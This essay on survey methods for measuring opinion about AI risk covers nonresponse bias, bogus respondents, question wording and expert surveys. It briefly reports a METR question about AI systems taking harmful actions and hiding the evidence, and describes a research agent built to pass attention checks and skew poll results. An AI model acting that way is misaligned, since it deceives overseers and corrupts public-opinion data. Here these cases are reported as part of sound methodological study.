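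Chance is unlikely to explain the 47-point lead for the bill's supporters, even in such a small sample. But it could easily explain the six-point difference between tech workers and everyone else, so the poll cannot establish that working in tech made people more favourable to the bill. AIPI also drew its respondents from web panels, whereas the margins of error assume random selection. "Works in tech" is a loose category that could include a recruiter at a software company and leave out a programmer at a bank.

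Pollsters can measure a small group more precisely by recruiting extra members of it, then weighting them down to their true share of the population. USC (2024) did this for Asian American, Black and Latino voters in a poll of 1,416 likely California voters. Doing the same for implementers would be expensive because voter files do not usually record people's jobs, so the pollster would have to contact many voters to find out which of them work with AI.

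### Reports from the workplace

Implementers should be more reliable when they describe their own work than when they predict a catastrophe. Loakman and Lin asked people who used AI at work whether their employer had endorsed it. 55% of practitioners and 43% of the public said their employer had not. Another 22% of practitioners said their employer had endorsed only some of the tools they used. Loakman and Lin see this as a data protection concern. An employer also cannot easily control risks from systems it does not know its staff are using.

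The question was whether the employer had mandated or recommended the tools. The 55% would therefore include practitioners whose company allows a chatbot without recommending it, and professors whose university lets them choose their own software, so it does not mean that more than half of practitioners were breaking rules.

People are less reliable when they have to estimate an effect, even on their own work. METR found this problem in a survey of how much AI helps technical workers, published in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

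AI's effects on speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI does not affect the rest of her work. Her output, measured by how long it would take to produce without AI, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times what it was. But she would not have built the website without AI, and it may add little to her research.

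METR suspects that even the answers about value may be too high. In early 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 software developers, who overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge the effect. In the 2026 survey, METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the experiment. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

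Selection may also have raised the figures, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Respondents' answers to the different questions were broadly consistent, but most of them could still be making the same mistake. METR nevertheless considers average gains of this size plausible.

It recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers such questions, since they might give less biased answers. That could help with estimates of value, because a manager sees what a whole team produces. But managers who rely on AI without working closely with it may be in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

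The same problem affects questions about risk. Engineers who misjudge how much time AI saves them may also misjudge how often it makes mistakes, especially since they cannot count mistakes they don't notice. Questions about specific events depend less on their judgement. METR also asked respondents what they allow AI systems to do without approval, how they review the results, and whether a system had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. METR has not yet analysed those answers in detail, but they may reveal more about risk than the productivity estimates do.

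### The AI company employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch and soon passed 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down.

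More than a thousand people signed the letter. That is a minimum for how many employees were willing to back its request, but it gives no estimate of the share who agreed. The organisers collected only signatures of support, whereas a survey team would have chosen whom to ask and recorded disagreement too. Employees who did not sign may have opposed the letter, supported it but preferred to stay silent, or never seen it.

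That minimum is a small part of the workforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* compares the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter may have circulated more widely at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed it, so these percentages don't establish that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried as Google DeepMind's.

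Employers' attitudes also affect what a signature means. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of these companies took little risk by signing and may even have pleased their managers. Signing may have taken more conviction at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day the letter appeared that rival companies' talk about AI was full of "doom". A copy of the list of signers in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 62 from Meta. Across all the companies, 267 people signed anonymously.

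The signers did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing development would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. A survey could have asked about each of these points separately, whereas the letter combined them in a single text that people could only accept or ignore.

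In other respects the letter is stronger evidence than an anonymous questionnaire. Most signers put their names to a public request, and they included people with the power to act on it, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A legislator can reasonably infer that a law creating such tools would have some support inside the industry. The signers' motives are harder to judge, since critics suspect large AI companies of favouring regulation to hold back smaller competitors.

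AI companies could find out how common the signers' views are, because they have complete lists of their employees. An independent team could draw a random sample from those lists and promise that no employer would see individual answers. It could then ask whether the government should prepare to slow AI development, with "no" as one of the options.

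## Who answers, and how that shifts the result

Even if a survey team drew names at random from a complete list of an AI company's employees, it would hear only from those who chose to reply. If worried employees were more likely to reply than relaxed ones, the survey would overstate worry.

Let p be the share of a population that holds some view, for example that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. People who hold the view respond at rate r1, and everyone else responds at rate r0. Of all the people invited, a fraction p·r1 hold the view and respond, while (1 − p)·r0 respond without holding it. The share of respondents who hold the view is therefore:

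p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0)

Suppose 10% of people hold a particular view and respond at a rate of 3%, while the rest respond at 1.5%. If a pollster invites 100,000 people, 300 of the 10,000 who hold the view will respond, along with 1,350 of the other 90,000. The pollster will report 300 out of 1,650, or about 18%, almost double the true figure. The usual margin of error on that result is less than two points. Inviting a million people would shrink the margin but leave the 18% unchanged.

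The error arose because the two groups responded at different rates, not because both rates were low. If 60% of those who held the view and 30% of the others had responded, the result would still have been 18%. If both groups had responded at 1%, it would have been right. A low response rate alone therefore does not prove that a survey is biased, because bias requires a link between answering and opinion. But a high response rate limits how wrong the result can be. If 90% of people respond and 18% of them hold the view, the true share must lie between 16% and 26%, whatever the other 10% think, whereas with a response rate below 2% it could be almost anything.

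### Response rates among AI researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The published response rate of 7.6% is based on surveys started. The rate is 5.3% for finished surveys and 4.3% for analysed ones.

These definitions matter when people compare surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own survey of researchers contrasts UCL's response rate, which it gives as 4%, with the 15% AI Impacts achieved in 2023. But the 4% counts analysed surveys, while the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. It is fairer to compare how many people reached the end, and AI Impacts still did much better, with 14% of those it invited against 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts offered researchers about $50 and sent many reminders, whereas UCL paid nothing and sent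 two.

About 30% of those who started the UCL survey did not finish it, compared with about 5% of those who answered any question in the AI Impacts survey. Dropout can also skew the results if people's opinions affect whether they finish, though some people quit because they are busy or bored.

Pew Research Center had similar trouble recruiting experts for its 2024 paired survey. According to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the first invitations produced very few completed interviews. Pew then rewrote them to emphasize the topic more and, after a small experiment, offered a $25 gift card. It surveyed 1,013 experts from 7,933 email addresses, or about 13%. The two changes could have affected the sample in opposite ways, since emphasizing the topic attracts people with strong feelings about it, while money attracts people without them.

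Loakman and Lin describe Pew's experts as people who had published on AI, but Pew also invited speakers from trade events such as AI and Big Data Expo North America. Pew's sample could include some people who implement technology but had never written a paper.

### Researchers who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take part in its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume, for some questions, that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. If researchers who share his view tend to refuse, the survey overstates concern.

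Other researchers ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not take part because she rarely answers strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects such surveys therefore attract more junior people. That would bias the result only if junior and senior researchers held different views. Some critics did respond, including Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who later regretted it.

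AI Impacts replies that researchers' opinions had little chance to affect whether they answered. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. This is reassuring about researchers who were new to the survey, but less so about people like Dietterich, who compared the questions with those of previous years and so already knew what to expect.

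AI Impacts also checked whether people already worried about AI had raised the risk estimates. The median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% both in the whole sample and among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so this is good evidence that the 5% was not the result of worried people being especially likely to respond. It does not show how many sceptics chose not to take part.

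Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If only a quarter of all invited researchers would have done so, the nonresponse formula implies that 30% of that quarter responded, compared with 10% of everyone else. That threefold difference is larger than the demographic gaps AI Impacts reports. Women, for example, responded about two-thirds as often as invited researchers overall. However, dislike of a survey's subject could affect willingness to answer more than gender does.

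AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have avoided the survey because of their opinions. It considers that figure unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small in any case, but the effect could be large. Of every 200 people invited, 30 responded, and 10% of the 170 who did not would be 17 people. In the worst case, all 17 thought the risk was below 5%. Including them would then reduce the share giving 5% or more from 15 out of 30 to 15 out of 47, or 32%, and the median would fall below 5%. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to its 2024 survey why they had not taken part, only 12 answered, and the two who objected to the likely consequences of such research did not necessarily think the risk was low.

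O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents probably selected themselves to some extent. How much this matters depends on the conclusion a reader wants to draw. About 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. If researchers with that worry had been only half as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 6%, still a small minority.

### Voters on panels

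Pollsters used to reach most respondents by phone, but few people now answer. According to SAN's *Inside America's political polling problem*, roughly one in three Americans took pollsters' calls about 30 years ago, while The New York Times now gets an answer from fewer than one in 50.

Response rates for standing panels look much higher, but they leave out people who never joined. In August 2024 Pew Research Center invited 5,961 members of its probability panel to answer questions about AI, and 91% did. The response rate was 3% when it also counted people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. Such panels still came fairly close to government benchmarks in Pew's 2021 comparison. A survey with a very low response rate can therefore be accurate, although no such benchmark exists for checking answers about fear of AI.

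Nonresponse may bias Pew's AI results only modestly, since people join the panel without knowing it will ask them about AI, and only 1% of those who started the August survey quit before finishing. Bias could still arise if people who distrust institutions refuse to join any panel and also distrust AI companies or the officials who would regulate them.

Another problem with opt-in panels is that many members do not give real answers. Pew calls people who rush through surveys for the reward, with no effort to tell the truth, "bogus respondents". In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on methods, explains why such people prefer opt-in panels. Five fake accounts that each took 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and receives fewer than two surveys a month, so cheating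 could earn at most about $22. Pew has an interest in defending its own kind of panel, but opt-in panels do give people more incentive to cheat.

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) found that about 4% to 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to choose positive answers. In Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), Andrew Mercer examined an opt-in sample of 11,114 adults from November 2024. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had invented. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no.

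How much bogus respondents distort a result depends on the question. If a fraction b of the sample is bogus and always answers yes, a true share p becomes (1 − b)·p + b. With 5% bogus respondents, measured support for an AI law would rise only slightly, from 60% to 62%. But if 2% of people had protested against a data centre, the poll would show almost 7%. Kennedy similarly says that opt-in polls can match probability polls on what adults in general think, but have produced badly wrong figures for young adults and for rare beliefs and behaviour.

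Fraudulent answers can distort a poll's results. In 2025 the Bible Society published YouGov polling that appeared to show monthly churchgoing in England and Wales rising from 8% of adults in 2018 to 12% in 2024, with a rise among young people too. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that the society withdrew the research after YouGov found fraudulent answers in the 2024 data. The British Social Attitudes survey had found no such rise among the young. Its figures, cited by Pew Research Center, put the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers at 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

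A check meant to remove bogus respondents can increase their share of the sample. Mercer asked people for their names and addresses and kept only those who appeared on a national voter file. The share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions rose from 7% to 12%. Honest people were more likely to withhold their addresses, so the check introduced a new kind of nonresponse bias. Discarding everyone who failed the trap questions worked better and cut the share to 1%.

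### Answers from AI systems

AI can now pose as a survey respondent. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that kept its survey answers consistent with an invented identity. His 2025 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reports that the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). The agent could also follow an instruction to push a poll's result in a chosen direction.

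Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 election. So few would have been enough because the race was close. If a poll of 1,000 people found 60% for an AI law and 40% against, more than 200 fake responses opposing it would have to be added to reverse the majority.

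Westwood showed that an AI agent can pass as a person, but not how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he did not test whether an agent could join a commercial panel and stay undetected while the company monitored its account over time. One of them works for Prolific, the survey platform, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%. Westwood noted Prolific's financial stake and said outsiders could not verify the result because the company had not shared its detection tool.

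A later study with no declared funding from a survey platform found that suspicious answers were more common. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tests to respondents on seven platforms and to people in person. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small (76 to 205 respondents per platform), and some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text from elsewhere. Even so, the difference between platforms is too large to be chance, so readers need to know which platform a survey used.

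Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that surveys about AI are especially vulnerable to AI-generated answers. They asked all respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. If AI agents or people who rely on them answer other questions about AI just as favourably, they could make the public look less worried about AI than it is.

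People still commit much of the fraud in online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social media groups where people trade advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

### What weighting can repair

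Weighting removes nonresponse bias when people's willingness to answer depends only on things the pollster weights by. Suppose half of a population are graduates, and 16% of graduates and 4% of non-graduates hold a view, so 10% hold it overall. If graduates respond twice as often as non-graduates, but opinion doesn't affect who responds within either group, the raw result is 12%. Weighting each group to half of the sample brings the result back to 10%.

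Now suppose that education has no direct effect on responding, but that in both groups people who hold the view are twice as likely to respond as people who do not. The raw result is 18%, as in the earlier example. Among those who respond, 27.6% of graduates and 7.7% of non-graduates hold the view. Weighting the two groups equally gives 17.6%, which removes almost none of the error, because weighting corrects the share of graduates in the sample but people who hold the view are still overrepresented within each group.

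A pollster could do better by weighting by something more closely tied to opinions about AI, such as how often people use it, but that requires reliable figures for the whole population, which are scarce. None exist for AI experts, so Pew Research Center left its experts' answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the experts who responded. AI Impacts looked up demographic details of many people who had not responded, which shows who is missing but not what they think.

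Fraud makes weighting less reliable because pollsters weight by what people report about themselves. Bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. If an opt-in sample has too few genuine young people, weighting young respondents up to their share of the population also gives more weight to people pretending to be young. Findings about how young adults view AI therefore need more scrutiny when they come from an opt-in panel.

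Errors can also cancel out and make a bad sample look good. Before any screening, Pew Research Center's weighted opt-in sample showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 election, within two points of each candidate's actual share. Removing suspected bogus respondents gave Harris a lead of three to seven points, depending on the method. Her supporters had been overrepresented among genuine respondents, but bogus respondents, who favoured Trump, had offset this. A pollster whose election figures look accurate could still mismeasure opinion on AI, since there is no reason to expect the same two errors to cancel on those questions.

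### Who never gets asked

Weighting cannot help when a survey leaves out a group entirely, because there are no answers from that group to count more heavily. The error equals the group's share of the population multiplied by the difference in opinion between the group and everyone else. If the group is a fifth of the population and its support for a policy is 30 points lower than everyone else's, measured support will be six points too high.

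Language limits who can answer a survey. UCL offered its survey only in English. The researchers it invited had all published in English, so most could probably read the questions, but the invitation list left out people who publish only in other languages. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they worked, 25% were in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Pew surveyed the American public in English and Spanish, and it cautions that its Asian American respondents mostly spoke English and may not represent Asian Americans as a whole.

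AI Impacts found that researchers whose first degree was from Asia responded only 84% as often as invited researchers overall, and that those who did respond gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Including more of them would have raised the survey's estimate of the risk, though critics suspect that the estimate is already too high.

Academic surveys of the public often neglect these problems. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, ten did not report where the participants came from. Among the rest, the most common sources were market research agencies and online crowdsourcing platforms. Tahaei and colleagues warn that online recruitment can exclude people without reliable internet access or the skills to use it. In 11 papers, none of the authors came from the countries under study, although some may have lived there. Thirty-eight papers did not report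 testing the questions before using them, so their authors may have missed wording that made little sense to some participants.

Such gaps can hide large differences within a country. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys that claimed to be nationally representative, in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%. The agencies' findings did not differ as much for the majority population. A national poll on AI could similarly be accurate overall but unreliable about a minority.

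Tahaei and colleagues faced the same limits. They recruited 50 people in each of six countries through Prolific, which let them choose one country per continent, but they accepted only fluent English speakers. They also discarded 12 of the 300 responses because the text appeared to come from an AI system or a website. They point out that they could have advertised the results as covering "six continents". However, their South American sample consisted only of Chileans who were fluent in English and had signed up to Prolific.

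## Asking people how likely or worrying a catastrophe is

The form of a question affects the answer, so even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not give a single figure for how dangerous they think AI is. Survey teams have asked for probabilities, odds, ratings of concern, a single greatest worry and a choice between scenarios. Each format can produce a percentage for a headline, but the percentages measure different things.

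### The researchers' 5%

The best-known figure, a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, comes from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the survey, which asked about catastrophe in two ways.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist one day, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction). AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human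 species".

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
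| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 10% median for extinction from losing control of AI looks illogical next to the 5% median for extinction from AI in general, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Nobody answered both questions, but groups chosen at random should hold similar views. The explanation may be that respondents preferred round numbers. When most answers near the middle are either 5% or 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as just over half the group answers 10% or more. That share was 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI in general, a gap that could be due to chance but was enough to double the median.

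A median can also stay the same when the answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as in 2016. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two gave similar answers to the rest. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon".

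The question about five outcomes measures a conditional probability, because respondents are told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Someone who thinks it has a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk from it at 3%. The three direct questions did not include that assumption, so their results should not be averaged with the 5%.

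According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Many respondents gave much higher or lower figures, so the claim suggests an agreement that did not exist. It also leaves out disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and reports that some mentioned other outcomes in written comments.

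Earlier surveys produced different numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which asked about the same five outcomes and found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad one. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That figure shows how many respondents found such a catastrophe plausible, not how likely they thought it was. "Plausible" has no fixed numerical meaning, so two researchers who both put the chance at 5% could answer differently.

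### AI Impacts' own tests of wording

AI Impacts found its largest wording effects in questions about timing. It asked half the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asked the others how many years would pass before the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers can be used to estimate when the chance reaches 50%, which was 34 years away for people given numbers of years and 17 years away for people given probabilities.

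The gap was even larger when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. The wording may not be the only cause, because people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

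Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence that even the average answer to such questions may be a poor guide to the future. Answers to the catastrophe questions seem steadier, but AI Impacts tested them less thoroughly. It varied the cause of the catastrophe and the time limit, but asked for a percentage in every version. If asking for a percentage itself inflates answers about rare events, all four results would be too high even though they agree.

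### Percentages and odds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts debated catastrophic risks with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For comparison, it also asked 912 members of the public, all college graduates, for their own estimates in percent. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

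In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample the probabilities of about ten events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for all causes, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for AI. Critics of risk surveys often quote the 750,000-fold drop for all causes, but the drop for AI alone was 600,000-fold.

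The difference would matter greatly to a government weighing costs against benefits. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an average of 160 million deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the institute changed both the format and the information people had. One possibility is that many people use small percentages to mean "unlikely" and do not distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview, the institute's research director gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

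Another possibility is that the examples lowered people's answers. When the institute removed the rarest examples in later work, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as possible, whatever the number. If so, 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of respondents' beliefs than 2%. Taken literally, the lower figure means that AI is a third as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 as a random newborn is to become president, and few respondents can have had evidence for such a precise estimate.

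People also misunderstand odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that they may think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. It still suggests that frequencies such as "5 in every 10,000" may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, and recommends giving the same figure in several formats.

A pollster could separate the explanations with a split-ballot experiment, in which random groups receive different versions of a question. Some people would answer in percent and others in odds, and half of each group would see the examples. This would show what caused the drop, but not which format is more accurate. To find that out, Karger proposes testing formats on rare events whose frequency is known. He asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that a given American would die from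 a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but by 2024 the institute had begun a larger experiment, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do produce more accurate answers.

### Whether the problem affects researchers

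By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. In the discussion below its announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees expected the effect to be smaller for these groups, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter agreed but noted that even a much smaller effect could be large. If the change of format lowered researchers' estimates only a hundredfold, their 5% would become 0.05%.

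AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny chance. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are even harder to explain as rounding.

This is a good argument against the rounding explanation, but the college graduates' answers weaken it as a defence of the 5%. Their median for extinction from all causes was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. Apparently, people can choose 5% without rounding up and then give a much lower answer when the question is asked differently.

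AI Impacts' other argument is stronger. People who have thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines have probably come across other rare risks to compare them with. If such comparisons reliably lowered people's estimates, these respondents should have given lower probabilities than other respondents. Their estimates were similar or somewhat higher. However, people who already thought the risk was high may have been more inclined to think about it, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of question format. AI Impacts could easily test for one by asking a random half of its next sample for odds.

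### Naming one greatest worry

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and received 3,718 written answers. One team member sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team then refined to 51. Each answer could count towards up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk was at 3.4%.

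This 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' 5%. The 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave to an event, while the 3% is the share of people who named a particular worry. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. Three of them worry about that most, and the other 97 worry more about misinformation or unemployment, which they consider almost certain. AI Impacts would report 5%, and O'Donovan and colleagues would report 3%. But O'Donovan and colleagues would also report 3% if those 97 thought extinction was impossible, so we can learn very little from their result about how likely researchers think extinction is.

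The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One answer in the safety category warned that artificial general intelligence was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", which could easily refer to a catastrophe. Combining all five categories would give a total between 4% and 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one. Some of those answers were about more ordinary failures, so the true share worried most about catastrophe is probably between 3% and that total. This is a minority on any count, as is the share for every other worry in the survey.

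The two teams draw opposite lessons for policy. AI Impacts argues that its survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, and that this alone justifies investigating the risk seriously, even if the exact percentages are unreliable. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, and that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

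AI Impacts' data support its modest conclusion. O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion needs a further argument, because what worries people most is not always what most deserves precautions. A homeowner may worry about her heating bill every month and never think about fire, yet still be right to buy fire insurance. O'Donovan and colleagues make a fairer criticism of AI Impacts when they object that treating researchers as forecasters gives them an authority they may not have. Grace and colleagues themselves caution that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting.

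AI Impacts' survey also shows that researchers can take a danger seriously without giving it priority over other problems. The survey included a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may follow its instructions to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. On other questions, 70% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, while 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

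### Rating how much concern something deserves

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. It was above 30% even for the lowest-ranked scenario.

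These percentages are much higher than those for the greatest worry because respondents could call every scenario a serious concern. Almost nine in ten did so for false information, yet only 8.8% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named misinformation as their greatest worry. A campaigner could cite the first figure to argue that researchers are alarmed about misinformation, and an opponent could cite the second to argue that they are not.

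Ratings of concern also combine likelihood and severity. Grace and colleagues point out that their data cannot show whether a respondent thought a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous or both. A researcher might give the same rating to deepfakes, because they already exist, and to engineered viruses, because a single attack could kill millions.

### Choosing the scenario that fits best

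Some survey teams describe possible futures and ask people which is closest to what they expect. This lets them ask about AI progress as a whole, but the method led to a dispute in November 2025 over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project to track the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

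The institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected first to the range of options. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less had no option to say so. Bouchard suspected that calling so much progress "slow" would make respondents expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that the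 question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Measuring how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers would require giving a different set to another random group.

Another problem was that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. That predicted vote share is different from the scenario's probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

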